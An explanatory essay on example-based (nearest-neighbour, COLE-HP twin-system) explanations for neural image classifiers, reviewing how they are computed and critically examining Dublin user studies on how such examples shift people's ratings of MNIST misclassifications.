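# How people judge a neural network's right and wrong classifications when shown nearest-neighbour explanations

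## What participants see and what they are asked

A nearest-neighbour explanation uses examples to explain an image classifier's output. A person sees an image, the label the classifier gave it, and a few images from the classifier's training data that are closest to it by some measure of similarity. Some researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people, have offered examples as explanations since the late 1990s. Far fewer have tested with volunteers whether the examples change how people judge a classifier's right and wrong answers. Much of this testing comes from University College Dublin and uses handwritten digits.

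*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) describes a trial in which the participant sees a handwritten digit that almost anyone would read as a 6, but that the program has labelled 0. The participant also sees three neighbours, which are handwritten digits from the program's training images. Each is labelled 0 but also looks like a 6. The participant then rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agree that the label 0 is correct and how far they agree that it is reasonable. The next digit then appears, with a label that may be right or wrong. A comparison group rates digits and labels without seeing the neighbours.

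An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of an image and outputs one label from a fixed list, which in these studies is the ten digits. The classifier here is a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. Its developers give it a large number of labelled images, called the training data, and a learning procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs mostly match the labels, so nobody writes rules for what makes a 6. The digits come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 images of single handwritten numerals, all centred and the same size. These images are easy to classify. Ford and Keane (2022) point out in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* that many networks score above 99% on MNIST.

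An image's ground truth is the label the dataset gives it, so even a handwritten digit that could be read as two different numbers has only one. The network misclassifies an image when it gives a different label. The digit in the trial, which the researchers call the query image, has the ground truth 6, so the label 0 is a misclassification whatever the neighbours look like.

A trained network outputs a label without reasons. A post-hoc explanation gives people material to inspect instead, produced by a separate procedure that runs after the prediction and does not change the network. Ford and Keane give the example of a classifier that finds a cancerous mass in an MRI scan. The system could show the doctor earlier scans with the same diagnosis, which is explanation by example, or highlight the region of the scan that most influenced the result. The digit studies use explanation by example,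 with a search method called COLE-HP that picks the neighbours using the network's own feature weights.

Such neighbours do not show how the network computed its answer. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) use an older distinction between transparency (how a system reached its answer) and justification (why the answer is a good one). They class explanation by example as justification, because it supplies evidence after the fact. Justification is an awkward role for the neighbours when the answer is wrong, as with the 6.

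### Wrong and still reasonable

A 6 classified as a 0 looks like a gross error when shown on its own. In a short companion paper, *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), Keane and Kenny argue that the network has nonetheless identified the digit reasonably "on the basis of its experience". In their account, the network learns the shape of a 0 only from training images labelled 0, and some of those look very like cursive 6s. Because the query image closely resembles them, a classifier that generalises from past examples will tend to label it 0. The fault lies in the examples, where somebody either wrote zeros with a flourish or labelled sixes wrongly. A person who had learned the numerals from the same examples might well make the same mistake.

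Participants rate correctness and reasonableness separately. To rate correctness, they compare the label with the digit. To rate reasonableness, they can compare the label with what the network had to learn from, and the neighbours are the only evidence of that on the screen. The neighbours have almost no bearing on correctness, because three odd zeros written by other people do not change what this writer wrote. The exception is perhaps a query image so ambiguous that it helps to know which shapes a 0 can take. Neighbours should therefore raise the reasonableness rating of an error like the 6 without changing its correctness rating, though this needs to be tested by experiment.

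Participants in the comparison group also judge whether a label is reasonable, but they must base that judgement on something else, perhaps on whether a hurried human reader could mix up the two shapes. Because the word "reasonable" does not specify a standard, a difference between the groups may reflect different standards as well as different opinions.

Ford and Keane's version of the scale runs from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). On the correctness question, the accurate answer is 5 for a right label and 1 for a misclassification, so a higher mean for misclassifications indicates that people are judging them less accurately. A 3 is harder to interpret because it can come from someone who cannot tell what the digit is, or from someone who can and thinks the label is partly defensible.

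### Judging the system as a whole

Participants rate individual labels, which gives item-level judgements, and the classifier as a whole, which gives system-level judgements. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), the fuller journal account of the digit experiments, reports both. Participants rated correctness and reasonableness at both levels, and trust and satisfaction at the system level only. A participant can mark every misclassification as wrong and still think well of the program if most of its labels were right. A few glaring errors can also leave a participant with a poor opinion of the program despite many right labels.

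For trust and satisfaction the Dublin group used two questionnaires of eight questions each. Both appear in a report on measurement by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, which they wrote in connection with a research programme of DARPA, the United States defence research agency. Respondents mark their agreement with each statement on the same five steps. In paraphrase the statements are these:

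| | Satisfaction with the explanation | Trust in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I understand from it how the tool works | I am confident in the tool and feel it works well |
| 2 | It is satisfying | Its outputs are very predictable |
| 3 | It has enough detail | It is very reliable and I can count on it to be right every time |
| 4 | It seems complete | I feel safe that I will get right answers if I rely on it |
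| 5 | It tells me how to use the tool | It works very quickly |
| 6 | It is useful to my goals | I am wary of it |
| 7 | It shows me how accurate the tool is | It does the task better than a human novice |
| 8 | It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to | I like using it to make decisions |

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Users can feel this and be mistaken, so a high satisfaction score is no evidence that they can predict the classifier or catch its errors. The researchers treat users' actual understanding and their performance with the system as separate things, each needing its own measure.

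The evidence behind the satisfaction questionnaire is modest. Hoffman and colleagues showed nine draft statements to 35 practitioners at a DARPA meeting and asked whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They then dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many respondents had found confusing. The answers were consistent across statements (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the items in a scale vary together, was 0.86). To test whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate explanations of things such as cruise control. Some explanations were deliberately sparse and partly false. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. But eight statements on a five-point scale can yield at most 40 points,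 so the volunteers cannot have answered the questionnaire in the form Hoffman and colleagues printed.

The trust questionnaire has less evidence behind it. Its developers assembled it from older scales for trust in automation and inferred its reliability from its similarity to them. They also warn that it assumes considerable experience with the system, and they recommend giving it repeatedly during an experiment. Participants in the digit studies have little such experience. In Ford and Keane's study, they filled in the questionnaires after each set of 21 labels. Some of the statements also don't suit the task, because participants who look at stored outputs can't tell whether the classifier works quickly and don't use it to make decisions. Ford and Keane analysed each question separately, so answers to the unsuitable statements are at least not hidden in an average.

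Researchers have continued to use the satisfaction questionnaire. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes a study that uses the same eight items but measures trust on a different, seven-point scale with separate parts for trust and distrust. "Trust" scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

### How close the task comes to real use

An experiment in which people rate labels on a screen could support a broad claim about how people respond to examples, or a practical claim that examples help someone do a job. The usual guide for telling these apart is a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It has three levels:

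- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on a real task. If the explanations are for doctors who make diagnoses, doctors make diagnoses with them, and the experimenter measures how well they do. A simpler or partial version of the task is acceptable, provided that domain experts carry it out.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps people and simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict from an explanation what the model will put out.
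- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. A formal property, such as the sparsity of a model, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Ford, Kenny and Keane class their experiments as mainly application-grounded because they see participants as debugging a classifier. This view has some support. Doshi-Velez and Kim list better identification of errors among the outcomes that an application-grounded study can measure. In Ford and Keane's study, which has the same kind of task, the labels were a trained network's actual outputs, including its misclassifications. Adults who have read numerals since childhood are also experts in the domain, as Ford and Keane stress, so the rating task could be called a partial task for domain experts.

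Debugging a classifier involves much more, however. A developer who found the mislabelled 6 would look for the cause, might suspect the odd zeros in the training data, would remove or relabel them, and would then retrain the network to see whether the error had gone. The neighbours could help with this work, but participants do none of it. The experimenter picks the outputs in advance, participants say how far they agree with each label, and nothing happens to the network afterwards. Participants need neither the network nor the neighbours to notice that a 6 is not a 0. The outcome measured is also their opinion, rather than the number of faults they have found and repaired.

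Another difficulty with digits as an application is that reading handwritten digits is a large part of postal code sorting, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list among the systems that need no explanation. They argue that it runs without human intervention and that people have good reason to trust it.

These studies belong at the human-grounded level and use materials from a real network. They can show how people's judgements shift when examples are in view, a general question that suits inexpensive, controlled tasks, but they cannot show that examples help a developer fix a classifier or a doctor overrule one. The digit experiments are a little unusual for human-grounded studies because they deliberately vary whether the prediction is correct, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim would ideally have such a test depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of the prediction's correctness.

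### Where the idea comes from

Nearest-neighbour explanations come from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving the most similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. In Keane and Kenny's example, a neural network predicts the price of a house accurately but gives no reason. A case-based program working on the same data finds houses with very similar features that sold for about that much, which serve as the explanation. Keane and Kenny call this pairing a twin system and trace the first true instances to 1999.

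Advocates of case-based reasoning have long claimed that it has a "natural" transparency because human experts also reason from precedents. Keane and Kenny note that researchers have not always tested this claim on users. For their 2019 review, they searched Google Scholar, checked 1,102 results by title and abstract, examined 379 papers more closely and read 90 in full. Of those 90, 34 described true twin systems. Fewer than five of all the papers they examined adequately tested whether cases made a model easier for people to interpret. An Irish group ran some of the rare controlled tests in the 2000s and found that users were more satisfied with a system when it showed them cases.

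Ford, Kenny and Keane put the share of papers with adequate user tests at about 1%, and the 2019 companion paper puts it below 1%. The exact figure depends on the denominator. Four papers would be 0.4% of the 1,102 search results, 1.1% of the 379 and 4.4% of the 90. Keane and Kenny read only those 90 in full, so the 1% is a rough indication of scale.

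## How the nearest-neighbour examples are found

The odd zeros shown beside the mislabelled 6 come from the case-based half of a twin system. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives an updated definition of a twin system, in which the network and a case-based technique, usually a nearest-neighbour search, run as separate modules on the same dataset. The network makes the prediction, and the search finds the examples using some description of what the network has learned, typically the weights it gives to features.

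The weights matter because an unweighted search treats every feature as equally important. A search for comparable houses, for example, picks poor matches if it weights floor space as heavily as location, when location affects the price far more. According to Keane and Kenny's review, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology began comparing ways to extract feature weights from a network around 1999. The group found that a weighted search worked better than an unweighted one and was less affected by noisy features.

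### From an image to a list of contributions

A convolutional network first turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers called features, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Training determines what each feature responds to, and none of them comes with a name. In the simplest design, a single last layer then calculates a score for every class. For a class c the score is

score(c) = x₁w₁(c) + x₂w₂(c) + … + xₙwₙ(c) + b(c)

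where wᵢ(c) is the weight that connects feature i to class c, and b(c) is a constant. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

Each product xᵢwᵢ(c) is one feature's contribution to the score. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed finding neighbours by comparing these contributions, a method they called COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations). The features alone describe the image whether or not they matter to the label, while the weights are the same for every image in a class. The products combine the two, and their sum plus the constant is the score that decided the label.

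COLE-HP is the version that calculates the products directly. HP stands for Hadamard product, which means multiplying two lists entry by entry:

x ⊙ w = (x₁w₁, x₂w₂, …, xₙwₙ)

Here w holds the weights for the predicted class. If there are more layers between the features and the scores, no single weight links a feature to a class, so COLE has to estimate the contributions with a saliency method, which works backwards from the score and divides it among the features. The *COLE* module in Xplique, a software library for explanation methods, by default multiplies each feature by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that feature. When only the last layer lies between the features and the scores, the gradient is the weight, so this gives the same products as COLE-HP.

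### The search itself

The program calculates the products for all the training images once and stores them. When a query image arrives, it calculates the query's products too and measures the distance from them to each stored list. For a query q and a training image t, the distance is

d(q, t) = ‖x(q) ⊙ w(q) − x(t) ⊙ w(t)‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. In the digit studies, participants see the three training images with the smallest distances.

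In the algorithm that Kenny and Keane published, w(q) is the set of weights for the class the network predicts for the query, and w(t) is the set for the class it predicts for that training image. The two sets are the same only when the two predictions are the same.

To see what the weighting does, suppose that a network with three features predicts the same class for the query and for two training images, A and B, and that its weights for this class are w = (1, 0.1, 0.5).

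| | Features | Products with w | Distance to query on features | Distance to query on products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0.1, 0.5) | | |
| A | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 0.3, 0.5) | 2 | 0.2 |

On the raw features, A is nearer to the query because it differs by 1 on the first feature, while B differs by 2 on the second. But the second feature has a weight of only 0.1, so B's difference becomes 0.2 and B is now the nearer image. The explanation therefore shows B, which matches the query on the feature that counts most towards the label. B may well look less like the query to a person. If the second feature responds to stroke thickness, for example, the participant would see a digit with visibly thicker or thinner strokes and might wonder why the program picked it.

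A third training image, C, shows why it matters which class's weights are used. Let C have the features (2, 1, 1.3), and let the weights for a second class be (1, −0.5, 1). With both constants at zero, the network still puts the query, A and B in the first class, but it puts C in the second by 2.8 to 2.75. C's raw features are only 0.3 from the query's. If the program applied the query's weights to every image, C would be at a distance of 0.15 and would rank above B. The published algorithm instead multiplies C's features by the weights for C's own class, which gives (2, −0.5, 1.3) and a distance of 1. A small change in features that takes an image across the boundary between two classes can therefore move it far down the list.

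### The neighbours of a misclassified image

When the network labels a 6 as 0, the program multiplies the query's features by the weights for 0. Training images that the network also labels 0 get the same weights, so they tend to be close to the query. Those it labels 6 get different weights and tend to end up farther away, as C did. The network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so most of those it labels 0 are 0s, and the three neighbours usually all have the ground truth 0.

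Keane and colleagues say the method finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query. The 2019 algorithm strongly tends to do this, but no rule requires it. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) describe COLE-HP as drawing its candidates from the predicted class, which would make this a requirement.

On either description, three neighbours whose labels match the network's output add very little evidence that the output is right, because the labels would match almost automatically even if it were wrong. A participant can learn from how the neighbours look instead.

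When the network labels a 6 as a 0, the search returns the three closest zeros it can find in the training data, even if none of them resembles the 6. Three ordinary zeros next to a plain 6 make the error easy to see. If the training data contains zeros that look like sixes, the search will tend to pick those, and the label begins to look defensible. This happened in the case of the 6, which Kenny and Keane took from a network they had trained on MNIST. Because the method always looks for the closest match, it tends to make errors look plausible wherever the data allows. The experiments address how much this affects people's ratings.

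Examples can also reveal a fault in what the network has learned. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, show a photograph of a zebra that a network had labelled "fence". Their method marks the parts of the images that mattered, which here were blue background and grass. This suggests that the network had learned to associate such scenery with fences, which might not have been obvious from the images without the marks.

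Some researchers require neighbours to come from the predicted class. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) argue that a program which justified the label "cat" with a similar picture of a dog would seem illogical, and that users might then ignore a correct prediction. This worry is sensible for correct predictions, but when the prediction is wrong, the requirement rules out neighbours from the true class, which would be a useful warning.

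### Testing fidelity to the network

The neighbours can explain the network only if the search reflects how the network classifies, a property called fidelity. Kenny and Keane measured fidelity by giving each test image the label of its nearest neighbours and calculating the share of test images on which that label matched the network's. This share is the agreement score, and a score of 1.0 means the labels matched on every test image.

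They chose datasets on which an unweighted search did relatively badly and the network did well. They also left out of the search any training images the network misclassified, so that the search would closely follow the network's class boundaries. They reasoned that, under those conditions, a rise in agreement shows that the weights capture what the network uses.

Their first experiment used small networks and seven tabular datasets, on subjects such as thyroid disease, credit default and positions in the game Connect-4. The unweighted search had a mean agreement of 0.911. Three methods that apply one set of weights to a whole dataset reached 0.944 to 0.954, though one of them ran on only four of the datasets. A method that fits a simple linear model around each query reached 0.933. Three versions of COLE, each with a different saliency method, reached 0.979 to 0.990, and the best used DeepLIFT.

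The second experiment compared that version with an unweighted search, and both used only the nearest neighbour. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Dataset | Number of features | Unweighted search | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 128 | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
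| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a large pre-trained network | 1,000 | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |

Part of the agreement in these near-perfect scores comes from the method itself. With several classes, the network's prediction determines which weights go into the products, for the query and for every training image. The search therefore uses information about the predicted class and is then tested on whether it recovers that class.

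The tabular results give a rough idea of how much this leak matters. In the four datasets with only two classes, the networks had a single output, and the algorithm used it for every record, so the predicted class could not leak in through the choice of weights. On these four, agreement with the network averaged 0.983 for the DeepLIFT version and 0.947 for the unweighted search. On the three datasets with more classes, the DeepLIFT version scored 1.000 every time, while the unweighted search averaged 0.863. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in a multi-class output layer may separate the classes more finely, but the leak would produce the same pattern. The two-class results are cleaner evidence, and they still favour COLE, with disagreement falling from about 5% to under 2%.

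For handwritten digits, the weighting makes hardly any difference to agreement with the network. The unweighted search already agreed with the network on 99.62% of MNIST images, so weighting could add at most 38 images in every 10,000. Agreement also depends only on the neighbour's class. In the worked example, A and B belong to the same class, so a search would score the same whichever it returned, even though the weighting is meant to choose between them and that choice determines what the participant sees.

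Removing the network's training errors also removes any training image of a 6 that the network labels 0. Such an image might be the most informative neighbour for the mislabelled 6, because it would show that the network makes this mistake repeatedly. When Kenny and Keane left these errors in, agreement was lower overall but the methods ranked much the same, so their comparison of the methods still holds.

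The 2019 tables also have no column for COLE-HP. Xplique's documentation says the original paper found the Hadamard product best, but the paper ranks DeepLIFT first. The discrepancy is smaller than it seems, because with a single last layer and the zero reference point that Kenny and Keane used, DeepLIFT applied to the class score gives the same products as COLE-HP. Their image networks had several layers after the features, though, so the figures are only indirect evidence for COLE-HP. A doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), claims that twin systems have the highest fidelity of the state-of-the-art methods it compares.

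Hanawa and colleagues used a different check, ranking the training images by similarity to a test image once with a trained network and once with one that had random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure does not depend on the network and cannot explain it. Distance between raw pixels failed because its calculation does not use the network. Distance between the features in the last hidden layer passed. They did not test COLE, but COLE-HP starts from the same kind of features.

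### Similar images and causes

Even a search that followed the network perfectly would not show whether the three zeros caused it to label the 6 as 0. The search compares images by the features and weights of the finished network and uses no record of how training produced them. If a developer kept one unusual zero out of the training data and added it to the search set afterwards, that zero could come out as the nearest neighbour without having had any effect on the network. The literature sometimes overlooks this distinction. A caption in the study by Ford and Keane, for example, describes the three neighbours as ones that "influenced the classification made".

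A training image influenced a prediction if the prediction would have been different without it. The direct way to test this is to remove the image, retrain the network and check the new output. Removing three unusual zeros from MNIST would probably change little, since thousands of other zeros would remain, some of them also unusual. The test also takes a lot of computation, because the network must be retrained for every image or group of images. By contrast, Kenny and Keane's program took less than two hours on a laptop to prepare all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for searching.

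Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. In the notation of Hanawa and colleagues, lightly adapted, the relevance of a training image t to a query q is

influence(q, t) = g(q) · H⁻¹g(t)

The loss is the number that training minimizes, and g is its gradient for one image, which determines the direction in which training on that image moves the network's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the training data, and its inverse adjusts for how readily the parameters move in each direction. The result estimates how much training on t affects the network's performance on q.

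Images that rank high on this measure often make odd explanations. In Hanawa and colleagues' tests, the top-ranked image shared the query's predicted class in only 37% of cases on average, compared with 88% for distance in the last hidden layer. They recommend a third measure, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which reached 99.6%. These percentages show how often the top example would seem to a user to support the label, not how accurately each measure estimates influence. Lay participants may notice that apparent support more than they notice accuracy.

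*Integrated Influence* (2025) refines the estimates by using a baseline dataset to get round the limits of leaving out one training item at a time, and reports better results at finding mislabelled training examples. That task is close to the case of the 6, where some of the zeros may be mislabelled sixes. Other researchers check the estimates by removing training examples. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, some of the training data deliberately misstates the origin of an Italian cheese as Canada. The researchers remove the ten examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether it repeats the falsehood less often. The attribution methods did better on this test than the simpler baselines.

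Removal tests on image generators suggest that a training image's similarity to a generated picture is an unreliable guide to its influence on that picture. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a generated car. When the researchers removed the training images most similar to it according to CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, and retrained the generator, it still produced a car. When they instead removed the images selected by their own attribution method, the result looked like a mixture of a car and a horse. This is only one picture, but *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result from a systematic comparison. Encoders that rank images by visual similarity alone put believable examples at the top but did relatively badly when the researchers measured the effect of removal.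 However, in *GUDA* (2026), which attributes pictures to whole groups of training images, a CLIP-based ranking was sometimes competitive, though it was usually weaker at identifying the single most important group.

These results apply only partly to COLE-HP, because they concern generators and rely on encoders from outside the model, whereas COLE-HP uses the classifier's own features and weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a standard that suits such methods better. It requires only that the similarity scores reflect the model's actual representation, and it makes no claim about influence. COLE-HP meets this standard when it takes its features from the layer that feeds the prediction. The three zeros are then training images that resemble the 6 on the features that raised its score for 0.

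Kenny and colleagues in Dublin have come closer to a causal test in their work on marking parts of images. They covered regions of the training images that their 2023 method had picked out as important, trained the network further on the altered images and measured its accuracy on new ones. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy fell to about 46%, compared with 62% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, accuracy was 66% with the important regions covered and 68% with random ones covered. The regions evidently mattered to what the network had learned about birds, but accuracy over a whole test set does not show whether a particular neighbour was responsible for a particular label.

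## Correctness ratings with and without examples

In three experiments on digit classification, published together in 2021, Kenny and colleagues found that people who saw examples rated the network's misclassifications as slightly more correct than did people who saw none, even though the neighbours have little bearing on whether a label is correct. Ratings of right labels stayed about the same. Both groups still rated the misclassifications as wrong, so the researchers' description of them as seeming "less incorrect" is fair.

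### How the experiments worked

In the first experiment, each participant rated 30 digits, of which the network had labelled 24 correctly and 6 wrongly. The second and third experiments, also described in *Play MNIST For Me!*, used nearly the same task but varied the shown error rate, which is the share of the items a participant sees that the network misclassified.

| Experiment | Items | Shown error rate | Number of misclassifications |
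|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Second | 30 | 3%, 30% or 60% | 1, 9 or 18 |
| Third | 25 | 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% | 1, 3, 5 or 7 |

The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages, assuming each participant rated 30 or 25 items. The network's real error rate was about 1%, far below all of these rates except the lowest.

The second experiment had 165 participants and the third had 184. The researchers recruited them on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and accepted only adult native English speakers who lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Ireland and had not taken part in the laboratory's earlier studies. They randomly assigned each person to one error rate and to a condition with or without examples, which made six groups of about 27 people in the second experiment and eight groups of 23 in the third.

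The classifications were real outputs of a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Because one run of the network produced so few errors, the researchers collected misclassifications from several runs. The first experiment included more than one type of error, but the second and third used only what the researchers call alternate-labelling errors, where the label is wrong but close, such as when a 6 looks like a 0 and is labelled 0. The results of the later two experiments therefore apply to mistakes that people might partly understand. Ratings could be different for a 7 labelled 8 for no visible reason.

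The researchers told all participants that the system was a program that had "learned" to classify written numbers. Participants in the examples condition then saw each query image with its label and its three nearest neighbours from the training data, found with the twin-system method. Participants in the control condition also saw three labelled digits beside each query image, but these were unrelated to it. Both groups therefore saw similar screens with the same amount to look at.

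All participants rated each label for correctness and reasonableness on the five-point scale, and filled in the trust and satisfaction questionnaires at the end. In a 2023 study by the same laboratory, Kenny and colleagues collected correctness ratings with the statement "The program's labelling of the image is correct", which is somewhat open to interpretation.

### The size of the difference

The table gives mean correctness ratings, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviation measures how widely participants' average ratings spread around the group mean.

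| | With examples | With unrelated digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, misclassifications | 1.82 (0.72) | 1.62 (0.58) | 0.20 |
| Second experiment, right labels | 4.73 (0.37) | 4.67 (0.48) | 0.06 |
| Third experiment, misclassifications | 1.40 (0.41) | 1.24 (0.37) | 0.16 |

The researchers report only that the two groups' ratings of right labels in the third experiment were almost identical. The first experiment had the same pattern, in which examples significantly raised correctness ratings for misclassifications but had no effect on those for right labels.

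The examples thus moved people away from the accurate rating of 1. Keane and colleagues write that explanations improved people's perceptions of incorrect items. This means that people thought better of wrong labels, which would be a slight loss for a developer who wanted volunteers to find faults.

The standardised difference, which is each difference divided by the typical spread within the two groups, is about 0.3 in the second experiment and 0.4 in the third (own arithmetic from the published means and standard deviations). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The average rise across the two experiments, weighted by their precision, is about 0.17 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.26 (also own arithmetic). This is equivalent to participants rating one misclassification in six a single step higher. The error rate participants saw had a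 larger effect on these ratings than the examples.

The small difference in ratings for misclassifications alone was significant at the 5% level in the second experiment and at the 1% level in the third. The researchers had first tested ratings of right and wrong classifications jointly, and in the second experiment that test was barely significant, with a p-value of about 0.047 when calculated from the published statistics. They had also chosen their sample sizes to detect a moderate effect. If the true standardised difference is 0.3, an experiment with 165 people would detect it only about half the time. The better evidence is that the same result appeared in all three experiments, although they all came from one laboratory and used digits from one dataset.

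Another weakness of the second experiment is that it excluded participants based on the same ratings it was measuring. The researchers excluded four people for inattention because they missed misclassifications that all the other participants noticed. This is a sensible way to catch careless volunteers, but a participant whom the examples had persuaded to accept an error could look the same as one who was not paying attention.

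Excluding four people could matter when the difference is 0.20. If all four had been in the control group and had rated every misclassification 5, including them would raise the control mean from 1.62 to about 1.78 and almost remove the difference. If they had been in the examples group and given the same ratings, including them would nearly double the difference. Neither extreme is likely. The researchers report no such exclusions from the third experiment, which is one reason to give its result more weight.

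### Errors still looked like errors

When shown examples, participants gave misclassifications a mean rating of 1.82 in the second experiment and 1.40 in the third, both in the bottom quarter of the scale. In the second experiment, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong labels, which shows how well people told the two apart, was 3.05 points in the control group and 2.91 in the examples group, or about 5% smaller. Ford and Keane, whose 2022 study built on these experiments, also say that participants still recognised the misclassifications as incorrect.

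That description holds for the averages but not necessarily for every participant or digit, since a mean of 1.82 can arise in very different ways. Most people might have chosen 2 where they would otherwise have chosen 1, in which case nobody is fooled and people are just a little less emphatic. Or participants might have used only the two ends of the scale, rating about 20% of misclassifications as 5 when they had examples and about 15% when they did not. The examples would then lead people to accept one additional error in every twenty, which would matter a good deal in a system that people rely on to catch mistakes.

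Counting how many errors received a 4 or a 5 in each condition would distinguish these cases, but the researchers report only mean ratings. Ford and Keane later sorted ratings into accepted and rejected labels, and found that people given examples identified 77% of MNIST misclassifications as errors. Everyone in that study saw examples, so there is no control group to compare this figure with.

### What the unrelated digits control for

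The researchers gave the control group three labelled digits too, which ruled out the mere presence of more digits as the cause of the rise. The rise must have something to do with which digits people saw or with what the researchers told them about the digits. Showing the control group only the query image would have been simpler, but any difference might then have come from the extra pictures, the longer time people spent looking at them, or the impression that the program had offered some reason for its answer.

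But unrelated digits may make an error look more foolish than it would alone. A participant might see a 6 labelled 0, with a 3, a 7 and a 4 shown as examples, and take those digits for the program's reasons. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes a related result for an accurate classifier. Users reported similar trust in it whether its explanations reflected the model or were random, but they followed its recommendations less often when the explanations were random.

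If something similar happened with the digits, part of the 0.20 would be a fall in the control group rather than a rise in the examples group. The control group's mean rating of 4.67 for right labels is evidence against a general fall, since those ratings had plenty of room to go down. But a person who sees a plain 4 labelled 4 needs no explanation and may ignore the three unrelated digits, while the same person might look to them for help when a label is doubtful. A third group that saw only the query image and its label would have settled whether examples raise the ratings or unrelated digits lower them.

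The labels also differ between the groups. When the network classifies a 6 as 0, the three neighbours will usually be labelled 0 too, so the examples group reads "0" four times on the screen. The control group's digits come from elsewhere in the dataset and need not repeat the label. Repetition might make 0 seem a more acceptable answer, whatever the neighbours look like. Showing three zeros chosen at random from the training data would test this, because they would repeat the label without resembling the query.

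The instructions may have differed as well. The researchers told participants in the examples condition that the model had learned from numbers labelled by humans. *Play MNIST For Me!* mentions this only for the examples condition and does not report whether the control group was told the same. If it wasn't, the comparison combines the effect of seeing the neighbours with the effect of being told where the labels came from.

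The sentence in the instructions could plausibly raise ratings by a fifth of a point on its own. Participants learn from it that a person labelled similar digits as zeros, which gives the label some authority. They may also suspect that the labeller was at fault and judge the program less harshly for learning from wrong labels. An experimenter could test this by giving the same sentence to a group that sees unrelated digits. Until someone does, it is unknown how much of the rise came from the neighbours rather than the instructions.

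### Why people might rate an error as more correct

The researchers argue that the examples show the model working consistently from misleading data, such as zeros shaped like sixes. They say that seeing this changes the participant's mental model of that one prediction and raises the rating.

The researchers rightly introduce this explanation with the word "presumably", since they did not test it. Bad training data can make a wrong label reasonable, but not correct. If the explanation is right, the reasonableness ratings of misclassifications should have risen at least as much as the correctness ratings, but they did not reliably rise in the second and third experiments. Participants may have disagreed so much about what "reasonable" means that a real effect was lost in the noise, as the researchers suspect, but the measured ratings still do not fit the explanation.

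Alternatively, some participants may have taken "correct" to mean correct given the program's training. The statement they rated may have concerned "the program's labelling", as it did in the 2023 study, and they had just heard that the program learned from labelled examples. A participant could be sure that the digit is a 6 and still agree that 0 is the correct output for a program with that training. In that case, the examples would have changed how participants interpreted the question without changing how they read the digit.

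Some evidence suggests that explanations can shift people's judgements towards the model's. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph and two possible labels and asked which label a network had chosen. People given no explanation mostly assumed that the network would choose the same label they would. They correctly predicted 85% of its right answers but only 33% of its mistakes.

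A second group in that experiment also saw four training images, two from each category, and maps of the regions that influenced the network's classification. This group predicted 44% of the mistakes. The examples and maps had made people less likely to assume that the network classifies images as a person would. But Yang and colleagues explicitly asked people to predict the network's classification. The Dublin participants had no such instruction, so they would have made the same shift only by reading one word loosely.

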